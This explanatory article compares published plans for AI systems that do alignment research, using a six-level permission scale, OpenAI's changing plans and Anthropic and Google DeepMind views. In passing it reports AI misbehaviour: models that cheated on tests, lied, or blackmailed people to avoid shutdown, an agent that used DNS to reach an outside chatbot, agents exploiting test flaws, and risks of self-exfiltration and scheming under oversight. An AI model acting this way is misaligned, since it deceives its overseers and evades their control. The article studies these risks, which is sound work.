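# How much autonomy published plans give automated alignment researchers

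## Answer-only AI, research agents and a scale of permissions

Alignment research is the work of making AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) says the leading developers have yet to find a clear method for training models that reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. Several AI companies, including OpenAI, and some independent researchers propose that AI systems should do much of this research. An AI system that does alignment research with little or no human help on each step is called an automated alignment researcher, or AAR.

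The proposals range from having the AI advise human researchers, who do everything else, to having it run the whole programme.

### One project, step by step

Much alignment research is experimental, and experimental projects repeat a cycle of steps. For example, a team might have a small language model, the kind of program that underlies chatbots, which is sycophantic, meaning it tends to agree when a user insists on something false. Someone on the team might propose fixing this by training the model on a few thousand conversations in which the reply politely contradicts a mistaken user.

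The team first chooses a question: does this training make the model less sycophantic? Then it designs an experiment. It collects 500 factual questions that the model gets right when asked plainly, asks each one again with a user pushing a wrong answer, and counts how often the model gives in. Someone writes the code for this test and runs it on the untrained copy for comparison.

The next step on the scale is a training run, meaning any computation that changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The term covers both an hour of fine-tuning on a small model and training a new frontier model (one of the most capable of its day), so permission to "start training runs" means little without a figure for their size.

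The team then reads the results. Suppose the untrained copy gave way on 40% of the questions and the trained copy on 15%, but in a further test the trained copy disputed one in five users who were right. The method may have reduced sycophancy, or it may have taught the model to contradict people. The team has to decide what to do next, which could mean getting better data, running a different test or giving up, and the loop starts again.

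Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides this kind of work into engineering and research. Engineering is writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training. Research is deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing the next idea. By mid-2026 Anthropic judged that its Claude models could match or beat skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in their ability to choose goals. So "AI does the research" can describe different arrangements, depending on which steps the speaker has in mind.

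### AI that only answers

An answer-only AI system, often called an oracle, returns answers to people and takes no other action. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined this design as a safety measure for AI more capable than any human. Such a system would have great power to act on its goals, which might be flawed. Fixing the goals had proved harder than expected, so they asked how much restricting the system's actions could help instead. The attraction, according to *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017), is that an oracle can influence the world only through its user. A person has to carry out any recommendation and can decline to do so.

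The person reading the answers is then the weak point. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) assumes a perfect box that lets out nothing but answers, and still finds a danger, because answers change what people do. A system with its own aims could flatter, bribe or blackmail its readers, or give advice that eventually led to its release. An answer may also be too hard to verify, so that a user who follows it carries out a plan without knowing what the plan is.

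Most of the remedies in this literature further restrict how the oracle communicates with its users. Developers could limit it to yes or no, or reset it after every question so that it cannot manipulate its users over a long period. A "low-bandwidth" oracle picks from a list of answers that people already believe to be safe. A "counterfactual" oracle shuts down before anyone reads what it wrote, so it has nothing to gain from manipulating the reader. These restrictions make the oracle less useful. A yes-or-no oracle could tell the sycophancy team whether the method was likely to work, but it could not explain why the trained copy had become contrary or propose better data.

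The debate is still open. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) responds to a current answer-only proposal, the "Scientist AI" of Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, with the 2012 warning that isolation guarantees little if the system's goals conflict with its users'.

Another objection is that systems that act will outcompete answer-only ones. The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that a system free to act will become more intelligent as well as more useful, because it can decide what to compute, use outside software and choose which new data to acquire. This objection applies strongly to research, since running an experiment is largely a matter of choosing what data to acquire.

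An answer-only design also slows research, because every step has to wait for a person. Pistillo and colleagues cite Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering: if people's steps take up a tenth of a project's time, making the rest instantaneous speeds up the project only tenfold. They also quote Anthropic's estimate that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. A plan justified by speed alone leaves open whether the faster research would be any good.

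### A scale of permissions

The usual alternative to an oracle is an agent. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an AI agent as a software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions in an environment. They also treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability, and any comparison of plans depends on this distinction. A very capable agent that must consult its user before each action has less autonomy than a mediocre one that nobody supervises.

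Several scales of autonomy already exist. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely controlling undersea equipment to the levels now used for self-driving cars. Feng and colleagues rank agents by the role left to the user, from operator down to observer. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks in AI research and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works end to end with little or no human involvement. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls for one framework to replace several overlapping ones. That is a fair complaint, so any new scale needs to be justified.

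The six-step scale below is this reference's own, because Epoch AI measures the work an AI does, while the plans are about what it is permitted to do. An agent might do nearly all the labour on a task and still need approval before it spends anything. Many of the plans also concern systems that nobody has built yet, so there is no work to measure. Each level of the scale includes the permissions of the levels below it.

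| Level | What the system may do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Answer questions | Every step, with the answers as advice |
| 1 | Write code that people run | Choose the question and the experiment, run the code, train the model, judge the results, decide what follows |
| 2 | Run code in a sandbox | Choose the question and the experiment, start any training, judge the results, decide what follows |
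| 3 | Start training runs within a budget | Choose the question and the experiment, set the budget, judge the results, decide what follows |
| 4 | Choose and carry out its own experiments | Choose the question, set the limits, judge the evidence, decide what follows |
| 5 | Judge the evidence, direct the programme and decide what follows | Nothing that the work requires, though they may keep the power to stop it |

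### The sycophancy project at each level

At level 0, a researcher describes the problem and the system answers at whatever length is useful. It can propose the training method, design the test with 500 questions, warn that the trained copy may turn contrary, and recommend an experiment to check. It could supply every good idea in the project, but nothing happens until a person acts on them.

At Level 1, the system also writes the test script, and a researcher runs it. This could reasonably be called answering, since code is only text, but it has its own level because a researcher who runs 400 lines without reading them executes the system's instructions on a real computer, with the researcher's own access rights. Anthropic describes its staff working in roughly this way between 2023 and 2025, when they used early chatbots to generate short pieces of code and copied them into text editors.

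At level 2 the agent runs the script itself in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that limits what the agent's code can reach. When the script crashes, the agent reads the error message, fixes the fault and tries again, then reports the baseline figure of 40%. This saves the researcher an afternoon, but a person still has to start the training, so no model has changed.

At level 3 the researcher hands over the conversations and tells the agent to train three copies with these settings, using no more than fifty hours of processor time. The agent launches the runs, restarts one that fails and tests all three copies. It does not add a fourth experiment. This level is still different in kind from the earlier ones, because one AI system is now shaping another. Pistillo and colleagues worry about the large-scale version, in which an agent with the wrong goals influences training so that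 its successors share those goals or carry a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input. The stakes are low with a small model that the team will throw away afterwards. A budget helps to keep them low, although it limits only the size of a run and not what people later do with the model.

Level 4 is self-directed experimentation. The researcher supplies the question and an allowance, then leaves. When the trained copy starts disputing users who are right, the agent builds a new set of conversations in which half the users are right, trains again, compares the copies and uses the results to choose the next experiment. A level 0 system might have recommended the same experiment, but the level 4 agent runs it without a person selecting it first. A person reads the report at the end and decides whether to believe it. By then the agent may have run thirty experiments and passed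 over a hundred others, so the person is judging evidence that the agent selected.

At level 5 the agent also does the judging. It concludes that the method works, closes the project, applies the method to other models and moves the programme on to another fault. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a technical report on an open model for mathematics and search, puts the top step of its own scale at a similar point, where the AI begins to set research objectives instead of working within objectives that people have set. Pistillo and colleagues split decision-making into setting the direction of research and authorizing steps that, if wrong, would have severe or hard-to-reverse consequences, such as a costly training run or the release of a model. A plan that lets the agent set the direction but requires humans to authorize such steps falls between levels 4 and 5, so a fair record of it would describe the split.

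### Who checks, and what the agent can reach

The risk of an arrangement depends on who checks the work and when, as well as on its level. A person might approve every training run beforehand, read a sample of the logs a week later, or leave the reading to another AI. The scale in *AutoResearch AI* (2026) reflects this by separating doing the research from having the authority to verify and accept it. At its middle level, the AI does substantial parts of the work, but only people decide whether to accept the result.

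Timing matters because an agent can keep running for hours after monitoring flags it. Pistillo and colleagues recount an incident at OpenAI in which an agent used DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, to reach an outside chatbot. Automatic monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the company didn't stop the run until two and a half hours after that.

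A check is also less useful when the checker cannot judge the work. Scalable oversight methods use AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. For example, one model might list the weak points in another's experiment so that the researcher knows where to look. Even when people can judge the work themselves, their approval may not reflect their own judgment. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which an AI agent was covertly assigned to favour one option, and the people using it chose that option 86% of the time. How much the agent influenced them depends on how often they would have chosen it anyway. Still, the result is a concern for answer-only designs, because a team that adopts every recommendation formally stays at level 0 while letting the AI direct its research.

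Scheming is the worst case for any check. A scheming AI covertly and strategically pursues a goal its developers did not intend, so it would have reason to behave well wherever it expected someone to look.

An agent's reach also matters, meaning whether it can access the internet, other agents, or production systems, which serve customers or train the company's real products. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs unsupervised all day but has only a calculator, so it has high autonomy and very little power. By the same reasoning, a level 2 agent with an open internet connection could do more harm than a level 4 agent that can access only one small model.

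### Grading the case for letting AI act

For each plan that goes beyond level 0, this reference also grades how explicitly the plan justifies doing so. The justification is argued if the plan gives reasons why the AI should act and not merely answer. Gwern's essay would qualify. The justification is implied if a reader can only infer the reasons, as when a company complains that it has too few safety researchers and then describes agents running experiments, without connecting the two. It is absent if the plan includes agents but neither states nor suggests a reason for them. A general case for using AI in alignment research does not count as argued, because an answer-only system could speed up research too. A bad argument does count, because the grades don't measure quality.

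Published plans leave a lot out. Where a document does not mention internet access or who approves a training run, the entry is "not stated", which implies neither permission nor a promise of restraint. The level recorded is the highest one the text clearly describes. Likewise, "absent" describes only the document, and its writers may well have unpublished reasons.

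## OpenAI's plan and how it changed

OpenAI has said since 2022 that it wants AI to do most of its alignment research. Jan Leike, who became its head of alignment in 2021, shaped the early version of the plan. That version required little more than a very good oracle. By 2026 the company was aiming for a system that sets its own research questions. Readers have to piece together the reasons for going that far, largely from two interviews Leike gave in 2023.

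### 2022: ideas and code, without the internet

In March 2022 Leike proposed that people build a "minimal viable product" for alignment, an AI system good enough at alignment research, and well enough aligned, to help them align a more capable successor. They would then repeat the process. He thought people might never find a complete solution to alignment on their own. His team also had more promising projects than researchers to pursue them, and automation would let a company use computing power to make progress.

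Leike thought this system could be very helpful without interacting with the real world or the open internet, and that it did not have to be fully aligned as long as it sometimes came up with something useful. He imagined sampling a hundred alignment ideas, or a million, from a future language model and keeping the best. That is level 0 regardless of the number of ideas, because the model only gives answers. Leike also hoped to use AI that writes code, which takes the proposal to level 1. The implied reason is that he had too few researchers and coding tools would save them time.

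OpenAI adopted the idea as company strategy in August 2022. In *Our approach to alignment research*, Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu wrote that language models are not independent agents "out of the box" and do not need unrestricted internet access to do alignment research, much of which consists of language or coding tasks. But they expected AI to take over more and more of the work, until it could "conceive, implement, study, and develop" better techniques than people had. Human researchers would move from producing research to reviewing it.

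The reassurances are weaker than they look, because "unrestricted" leaves room for some internet access and "out of the box" describes a model before anyone has built it into something else. OpenAI also did not specify who would run the experiments a system needs to study a technique. If people run them, the arrangement stays at level 1, but if the system picks and runs them, it is at level 4. The statement therefore clearly describes no more than level 1. The justification is again implied. The three wanted faster and better research than people could manage, but they did not discuss whether the AI would have to act to provide it.

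OpenAI acknowledged that the whole plan could fail because a model good enough to help with alignment research might already be dangerous unless it is properly aligned. It hoped that a "narrower" system, with human-level skill only in the relevant fields, would be easier to align than a general one.

### The superalignment announcement

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a team to carry out the plan, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's cofounder and chief scientist. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) within four years, using 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured so far. The first step was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which the company would then run on a vast scale.

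Nearly all the technical detail concerns how to align this researcher. The team would train it on tasks that people find hard to judge, using other AI systems to help with the judging, and would automate the search for problems in its behaviour and internal workings. It would also deliberately train misaligned models to check that its methods caught them. OpenAI does not state in the plan whether the researcher could run code, start training runs, choose its experiments or use the internet. Its level of autonomy is therefore "not stated", and the justification is absent. The word "researcher" suggests a system that acts, but the only reason given for automation is that it lets the company apply a lot of computing power to the problem, and the company could apply just as much to a system that only answers questions.

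OpenAI had just used GPT-4, then its best model, to explain individual neurons in the older GPT-2. Leike described the project to Wiblin in an interview for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives careers advice. GPT-4 looked at how strongly a neuron responded to each piece of a text and proposed an explanation, for example that the neuron responds to things connected with Canada. GPT-4 then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activity on fresh text, and the accuracy of the prediction determined the explanation's score. The team ran this on about 300,000 neurons. Most of the explanations were poor, but Leike saw the project as a glimpse of future automated alignment research. GPT-4 only answered the same few kinds of question, hundreds of thousands of times, in a loop that people had written.

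### What the researcher would do

Leike was much more specific about the system's work in a July 2023 podcast interview with Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. He divided the work into two kinds. The first is ordinary machine-learning engineering, which means implementing experiments, running them and looking at the results. The second is answering questions particular to alignment, such as which experiments would improve scalable oversight, or what to do next after finishing a paper. Leike expected the wider field to automate the engineering, and saw his own team's job as automating the rest. When Filan asked whether this covered everything from choosing research directions to deciding which script to run next, Leike agreed.

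This is level 4 because the system would choose experiments as well as run them. The size of training runs, internet access and approval of individual steps are "not stated".

Leike may not have thought he needed to justify these permissions. He told Wiblin that others would build a system good at machine-learning research whether or not OpenAI did, so the team was not trying to build one. The team's job was to make such a system trustworthy enough for people to rely on its alignment research. On this view, the plan takes it as given that AI will run experiments and is meant to prepare for that.

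Leike still expected people to judge the results. When Wiblin raised a listener's worry that an alignment method might contain hidden weaknesses, Leike replied that it was too simple to picture people pressing a button and following whatever instructions came out. The system would begin by aligning the next model in the series. People would be "very in the loop", look at all the results, publish them and ask others for their opinion, while automated tools monitored the system. He wanted people to keep some control even in the long run, when they could no longer understand everything the AI did.

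The danger Leike singled out was self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of the company's control, either by breaking through security or by persuading an engineer to do it. He proposed deciding whether to run the system at all by measuring how good a model is at this and comparing the result with how much the model helps alignment research. Leike did not make the connection, but the permission level affects this risk, because a model that runs code can attack the security directly as well as persuade someone, while a model that only answers has to rely on persuasion.

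The plan needs a period in which models are already useful for research but not yet dangerous. Filan doubted that there would be one. He suggested that the skills of a good alignment researcher, who has to be creative, plan towards a goal and think well about how AI systems go wrong, might be dangerous in combination. He also asked what problems would be left for such a system to solve if OpenAI could already align it. Leike answered that the order in which skills appear is an empirical question, and that a roughly human-level system could work on aligning its successors, which would pose new problems. In 2023 GPT-4 was safe enough but not very useful. Leike said that it could not exfiltrate itself, and that it had given his team little help even after they fine-tuned it on alignment data.

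### The arithmetic of automating 99% of the work

Leike told Filan that he would want to automate 99% or 99.9% of the tasks, because research output would then rise 10, 100 or 1,000 times. The sum behind this is short. Suppose a project used to take one person-year, and AI now does a share *f* of that work without using any human time. People have to supply only 1 − *f* of a person-year, so the same staff can complete 1/(1 − *f*) times as many projects. As with Amdahl's law, leaving a tenth of the work to people caps the gain at tenfold, and leaving a hundredth caps it at a hundredfold. (Leike's tenfold figure therefore belongs to 90% automation.)

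Leike's target of a hundredfold gain also implies a case for letting AI run experiments. If researchers still spend a tenth of their time launching experiments, restarting them when they crash and collecting the results, output can rise at most tenfold, however good the AI's ideas are. A hundredfold gain requires AI to run the experiments, and most likely to choose them too, since choosing well takes a researcher more than a hundredth of the working week. The target therefore rules out levels 0 and 1 and makes little sense below level 4. Leike never drew this conclusion himself. In the interviews, he gave the target and listed running experiments among the tasks, but he did not ask how far a system that only answers questions could get.

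The calculation leaves out the time people spend checking, which matters a lot in a plan that keeps them in the loop. If checking a piece of AI work takes a fraction *c* of the time a person would have needed to do it, people's share of the original work is (1 − *f*) + *cf*. The last column below sets *c* at 5%, an invented and probably optimistic figure.

| Share of work automated | Work left to people | Largest gain with no checking | Largest gain with 5% checking |
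|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 10 times | 6.9 times |
| 99% | 1% | 100 times | 16.8 times |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1,000 times | 19.6 times |

When checking is included, going from 99% to 99.9% hardly helps. The gain cannot exceed 1/*c*, which is 20 here, so people could reach the thousandfold figure only if they checked work in less than a thousandth of the time they would take to do it.

Leike's own staffing figures show how little time that would leave. His team had about 20 people, and he did not expect it to pass a hundred within the four years, but he spoke of millions of virtual employees. If a hundred people supervised one million virtual employees, each person would be responsible for ten thousand. If every virtual employee filed one report a day, a supervisor working eight hours would have just under three seconds to read each one. Wiblin asked whether people might lose touch with what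 was going on. Leike agreed that this was the problem and said his team existed to solve it.

### Is checking research easier than doing it?

Leike begins his answer to the checking problem with a claim he made in both 2022 texts and both interviews, that evaluating alignment research is easier than producing it. He compared evaluation to buying a smartphone, which is far easier than building one, and to hiring, where a manager can tell whether someone is doing a good job without being able to do that job. He also cited a class of computer science problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, and peer review, which takes much less effort than the research itself.

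These comparisons support the claim to very different degrees. In the computer-science problems, a short program can confirm a solution with certainty. A phone buyer can judge the phone by using it. Nobody can check a proposal for aligning superintelligence in either way before it has to work. Leike told Filan that there is no ground truth for the task he cared about most, and that experts disagree about which directions are promising. He also pointed out to Wiblin that fake research has sometimes gone undetected for decades. He claimed only that checking is easier than doing. That seems right, but the plan needs checking to be easier by a factor of a hundred or more.

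The rest of the answer is scalable oversight, for which OpenAI had some evidence. It reported that people found 50% more flaws in summaries when they saw criticisms from a model it had trained. Leike wanted to extend the method to harder work. To test it, experimenters take a good piece of work and have a person or a model plant a subtle flaw in a copy. They show a reviewer one of the two versions at random and record how often the reviewer spots the flaw, with and without AI help. The experimenters don't need to know the perfect answer, because they already know which version is worse.

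Another test checks whether a model can detect problems that it does not mention. The researchers train one copy of the model to tell flawed work from sound work, then ask another copy to critique the same work. If the trained copy often detects flaws that the critiques leave out, people cannot rely on the critiques.

Filan worried about a loop in which people reward critiques that merely sound good, use those critiques to judge the next system, and get steadily better at picking out whatever sounds good to them. Leike called this an important and valid concern and proposed measuring it, for example by deliberately training a deceptive model and seeing whether the oversight caught it. That would be informative about the kinds of deception the experimenters thought to build in. It is harder to see how anyone would build in a mistaken research direction, and Leike says alignment researchers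 disagree most about which directions to choose.

### Does a researcher need long-run goals?

A system that plans a research programme over months might develop its own goals. Leike told Filan that long-run goals were "not needed at all". People could give the system small, well-defined tasks, such as writing the code for an experiment, interpreting a set of results, or suggesting what to do after a paper. To do each one well, it would only need to plan over the next few thousand tokens, the fragments of words that a language model produces one at a time. A general recipe would then string the tasks together, as in Auto-GPT, a 2023 program that had GPT-4 pursue a goal by repeatedly prompting itself.

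Filan thought this was in tension with automating 99.9% of the work. Much of the difficulty of alignment research is figuring out what it would take to get an aligned AI, so a system that does nearly all the research has to figure that out too. Even the small task of looking at some results and deciding what to do next requires judging which project would do most to solve the problem in four years.

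Leike accepted that the system would need the broader goal and said that people could put it in the prompt. He argued that, during training, people would reward a suggestion as soon as it looked like a good direction, without waiting to see whether the project succeeded. OpenAI had recently trained a model to do mathematics by rewarding each step of a solution, and this had worked much better than rewarding only the final answer. A model trained this way is never rewarded for a scheme that succeeds years later, so training puts less pressure on it to form such schemes.

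That is a real advantage, but it does not meet the objection, because a chain of short tasks can pursue a long-run goal even if no single step does. The permission level also applies to the whole chain, since each step may only produce an answer while the system as a whole chooses and runs experiments. Leike's argument would support a more cautious design equally well. If the tasks are small and self-contained, a person could check the work between them, but the 99.9% target removes that person.

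Later in the interview, Filan returned to the subject and suggested that language models might pick up long-term goals by imitating text from people who have them, such as scientists who write papers to advance a project or a career. Leike replied that models learn simple patterns first, and that modelling someone's long-term plans is so complicated that they should learn it among the last. He wanted researchers to measure this rather than assume it. His argument gets weaker as models become more capable, and the plan was always to wait for more capable models.

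Leike also conceded that training on short steps might produce a less capable automated researcher than training on final results. He thought OpenAI could accept this because an automated alignment researcher only has to be useful to its owner and doesn't have to compete with other companies' products, as a chatbot does.

### An intern in 2026 and a researcher by 2028

The Superalignment team lasted ten months. Leike and Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Leike went to Anthropic, where he continued working on automating alignment research. In February 2026, OpenAI also disbanded a later, separate group called Mission Alignment and moved its members to other roles, according to *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026).

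OpenAI widened its goal of automating research. In October 2025 Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, said the company expected AI that could do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028, The Information reported. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, described the later goal as an AI that would handle entire research projects by itself, "not just answer questions".

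The company announced in September 2026 that it had reached the first goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an intern as a system that does clearly specified research work "under human direction", some of which would take a skilled person several days. People choose the task and the agent does it. This is level 2, or level 3 if the task includes training a model, and the definition leaves open whether it does. Under Leike's 2023 timetable, the automated alignment researcher would have been mostly finished by about the same time.

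According to Fortune (2026), the 2028 system would go further, setting its own research questions and running experiments with less human supervision. This goal lies between levels 4 and 5, because people still choose the question at level 4. OpenAI says that people will supervise the researcher, and that for now they set the research priorities, choose which ideas and results to follow up, and make the decisions about scaling, pausing and deploying systems. It does not specify which of these decisions people would keep in 2028. Training budgets and internet access for the 2028 system are also "not stated", although the same document covers the company's pause in some training that summer after a security incident.

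OpenAI also acknowledges that as automation advances, the tasks hardest to automate take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck, which is consistent with the arithmetic. Its agents were still far from 99%. Among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention.

By this time the purpose of the plan had changed. In 2023 Leike did not want his team to build a machine-learning researcher, but in 2026 OpenAI was building one, on the grounds that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". Leike had warned in his original proposal that a system able to speed up alignment research might be very similar to one that speeds up AI progress even more.

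The company now gave more reasons for automating research than it had in 2023. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) doubts that, without help from more powerful AI, anyone will soon have a good theory of how AI systems generalise to situations unlike their training. He adds that progress on alignment has usually been closely linked to progress in AI generally, and that defending against dangerous AI will take powerful, aligned AI. He also calls the study of these systems largely an experimental science. That could be the start of an argument like Gwern's for letting the AI act, but Pachocki does not take it that far. Neither he nor the company compares the automated researcher with a system that only answers questions, so the justification for the 2028 goal is still implied. His own practice in 2026 was more conservative than the goal. The Decoder reported that he let AI run experiments that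 used to take him a week of coding, but would not let it "take the reins and design the whole thing".

The new plan also undercuts Leike's defence on long-run goals, which relied on rewarding short steps and staying out of the competition between companies. Pachocki explains that OpenAI trains its reasoning models on the outcome of their reasoning and deliberately leaves the reasoning itself unsupervised, so that the models have no direct incentive to hide anything in it. This is a safety measure, but it is close to the opposite of rewarding each step. He warns that a model whose thoughts seem aligned can learn to change them to reach its goal if it is trained hard enough on very difficult objectives. He also writes that OpenAI is directing its research towards AI that improves itself because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier, which makes the automated researcher part of the competition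 that Leike thought it could avoid.

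## What Anthropic and Google DeepMind say research agents will do

When Leike moved to Anthropic in 2024, the company's main public statement on safety, *Core views on AI safety* (2023), contained nothing like OpenAI's plan. It left open whether future AI systems would "act independently or merely generate information for humans". By 2026 Anthropic was running agents that chose their own alignment experiments. Much of the reasoning behind that change appears in posts by its researchers, which do not commit the company. Google DeepMind has published a far more detailed official plan, but automated research plays a smaller part in it.

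### Anthropic before 2026

In its 2023 statement, Anthropic gave AI a supporting role. It expected models to "assist with alignment research" once training had made them more honest and more willing to accept correction. It also wanted AI to help people supervise other AI, for example by generating inputs likely to provoke bad behaviour and then training the model to respond better. It favoured "process-oriented learning", which rewards a system for its steps rather than its final result. Leike proposed the same approach for OpenAI's automated researcher a few months later.

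Anthropic also called experiments on AI systems its primary source of "ground truth", but it did not use this to argue for letting AI run the experiments.

Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, goes much further in *The Checklist* (2024). He presents it as a personal view and warns that most of his colleagues would disagree with at least a few major points. He divides the future into three periods, starting with one of preparation. The second, "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework", begins when AI can replace a person in any remote job, including AI research. Before it ends, researchers must work out how to align substantially superhuman AI, or at least how to make it reliably accept correction. Bowman thinks people are unlikely to recover from a major mistake after that.

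Bowman expected to rely largely on human-level automated researchers for alignment research. People would mainly need to understand the situation well enough to judge how the work was going. But he doubted that Anthropic would give models full access to change its infrastructure and code unless it became much better at verifying their alignment. He also wanted safeguards that would stop a model from doing serious harm even if it tried.

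### Leike's case for a human-level researcher

In his January 2026 post *Alignment is not solved*, Leike argues that Anthropic has to build a model that is as good at alignment research as its own staff, and that they trust more than themselves to do the research well. He reasons that Anthropic does not have to align superintelligence directly, because if people could eventually work out how to do it, a model that matches them could too. OpenAI's 2023 plan proposed the same "roughly human-level" researcher, but Leike sets a higher standard of trust.

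Leike's optimism comes mostly from what happened in 2025. Companies were heavily using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. He had worried that this would produce agents that secretly pursued their own goals. The early signs were bad. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on software tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most of the models he discusses would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Leike was nervous enough to write an internal memo about it, which he now says "didn't age well".

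He changed his mind because of evidence from automated auditing. One AI agent sets up a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to get the model under test to misbehave. Another model then judges the transcript. On this measure, Claude improved markedly between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's models also improved. Some fixes were simple. For example, Anthropic added training data aimed at "agentic misalignment", the group of failures that includes blackmail, and the rate of these failures fell to essentially zero.

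Leike expects the automated researcher to arrive through many small improvements to existing models, which already write almost all of his colleagues' research code. Anthropic could then improve its safeguards at each step instead of needing to get everything right for a single large jump in capability.

He acknowledges limits to this evidence. Researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what their models produce. Once they cannot, improving a model will feel like raising its score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. Anthropic's scalable oversight researchers also spent much of 2025 on hard "fuzzy" tasks and made little progress. Experts have to judge the quality of work on these tasks, and they may disagree. Alignment research is itself a hard fuzzy task, so the lack of much progress looks like a serious problem for the plan.

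### Turning alignment research into scores

Leike answers that many parts of alignment research can be made "crisp", meaning that they have a clear test of success. Automated auditing measures how well a company's released models behave. Automated red-teaming, in which AI attacks the safeguards, measures how well control methods prevent harm from a model that may be misaligned.

For scalable oversight, one measure is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains it with a weak model that teaches a stronger one, as people might one day have to teach AI smarter than themselves:

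PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (student's best possible score − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher answers 60% of questions correctly, and the student would reach 90% if it trained on the right answers. If the student reaches 75% after training only on the teacher's flawed answers, it has recovered half the gap, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. An agent can try a method, check the score and try another without anyone having to judge whether each idea was good.

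Where no such measure exists, Leike suggests writing a detailed marking scheme, letting the agents optimise against it, and closing loopholes until the agents produce something interesting.

People still have to decide whether a score measures what they care about. The experimenters can calculate a PGR only because they know the right answers, which they would not have for a superintelligence. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) of Google DeepMind's safety team call auditing very tractable but think it is unclear whether it matters for "existential safety", their term for preventing the worst catastrophes. They think a test that could reliably catch a deceptive model would matter enormously but looks intractable to build. Their team still takes audits seriously enough to have built its own auditing tool. The falling failure rates Leike cites mainly show that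 Anthropic can fix problems it can see, but his plan requires researchers to trust a model more than they trust themselves.

### Can many experiments make up for poor judgement?

Current models also lack what researchers call taste, a sense of which ideas are worth trying. Leike suggests training models on examples of good taste. If that fails, the models could try lots of ideas, including many that a better researcher would skip. People would filter the findings and have the models replicate the most interesting ones many times.

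Even if AI lacks research taste, Leike argues, automating the engineering would let researchers do much more, because decisions of taste take up only a very small part of their time. The gains were still modest when he wrote. In an informal poll around November 2025, alignment managers at Anthropic were willing to give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. A manager who would give up at most 25% is judging that the tools raise the remaining staff's output by about a third. Leike had wanted a hundredfold gain in 2023. Estimates then rose quickly. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 research staff, whose median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with AI, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

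Trying many ideas works well if bad ones pass the test only by luck. As an invented example, suppose agents test 1,000 ideas, of which ten work. The test passes 80% of the good ideas and 5% of the bad ones, except for 20 bad ideas that exploit a flaw in the test and pass every time. Repeating the test would filter out most of the bad ideas that passed by luck, but not those 20.

| | Good ideas left | Bad ideas left by luck | Bad ideas that exploit the test |
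|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 970 | 20 |
| After one test | 8 | 49 | 20 |
| After one replication | 6 | 2 | 20 |
| After two replications | 5 | 0 | 20 |

Replication removes nearly all the lucky results but doesn't fix the flaw in the test, so four-fifths of the surviving ideas are worthless. Someone has to notice the flaw to identify the worthless ideas. Anthropic caught its own agents exploiting flaws of this kind.

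A reader replying to Leike's post argues that shared mistakes would be much harder to catch in automated research. Human science corrects itself because different groups work independently, make different mistakes and criticise each other. If copies of one model, or of a few closely related ones, did most of the research, they would tend to make the same mistakes. The whole field could then go wrong with no independent group to notice.

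The commenter also disputes that judgement is a separate part of the work. An agent writing code for an experiment makes dozens of small choices, such as how to organise the code, what to plot and which patterns to mention. Leike's remedies depend on people being able to find the points where judgement matters and check them. If it matters everywhere, checking all of it would take too much work. The commenter expects errors of judgement to become more common, because models currently learn good judgement from human work, such as the explanations mathematicians write for their proofs. Once models exceed human ability, they will have less of this work to learn from, and developers will have to rely more on training them to produce whatever evaluators prefer.

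This objection weakens Leike's point about time. Deciding what to plot may take a researcher ten seconds and can still hide the most important result. Replication by the same model would not help much, for the reason in the table. Using models from several companies might help, but the commenter does not measure how similar different models' errors are. An answer-only system would share many of these weaknesses, since it could propose a bad test or misread a result. But if people wrote the code and ran the experiments, they would make some of the small choices independently and have more chances to notice problems.

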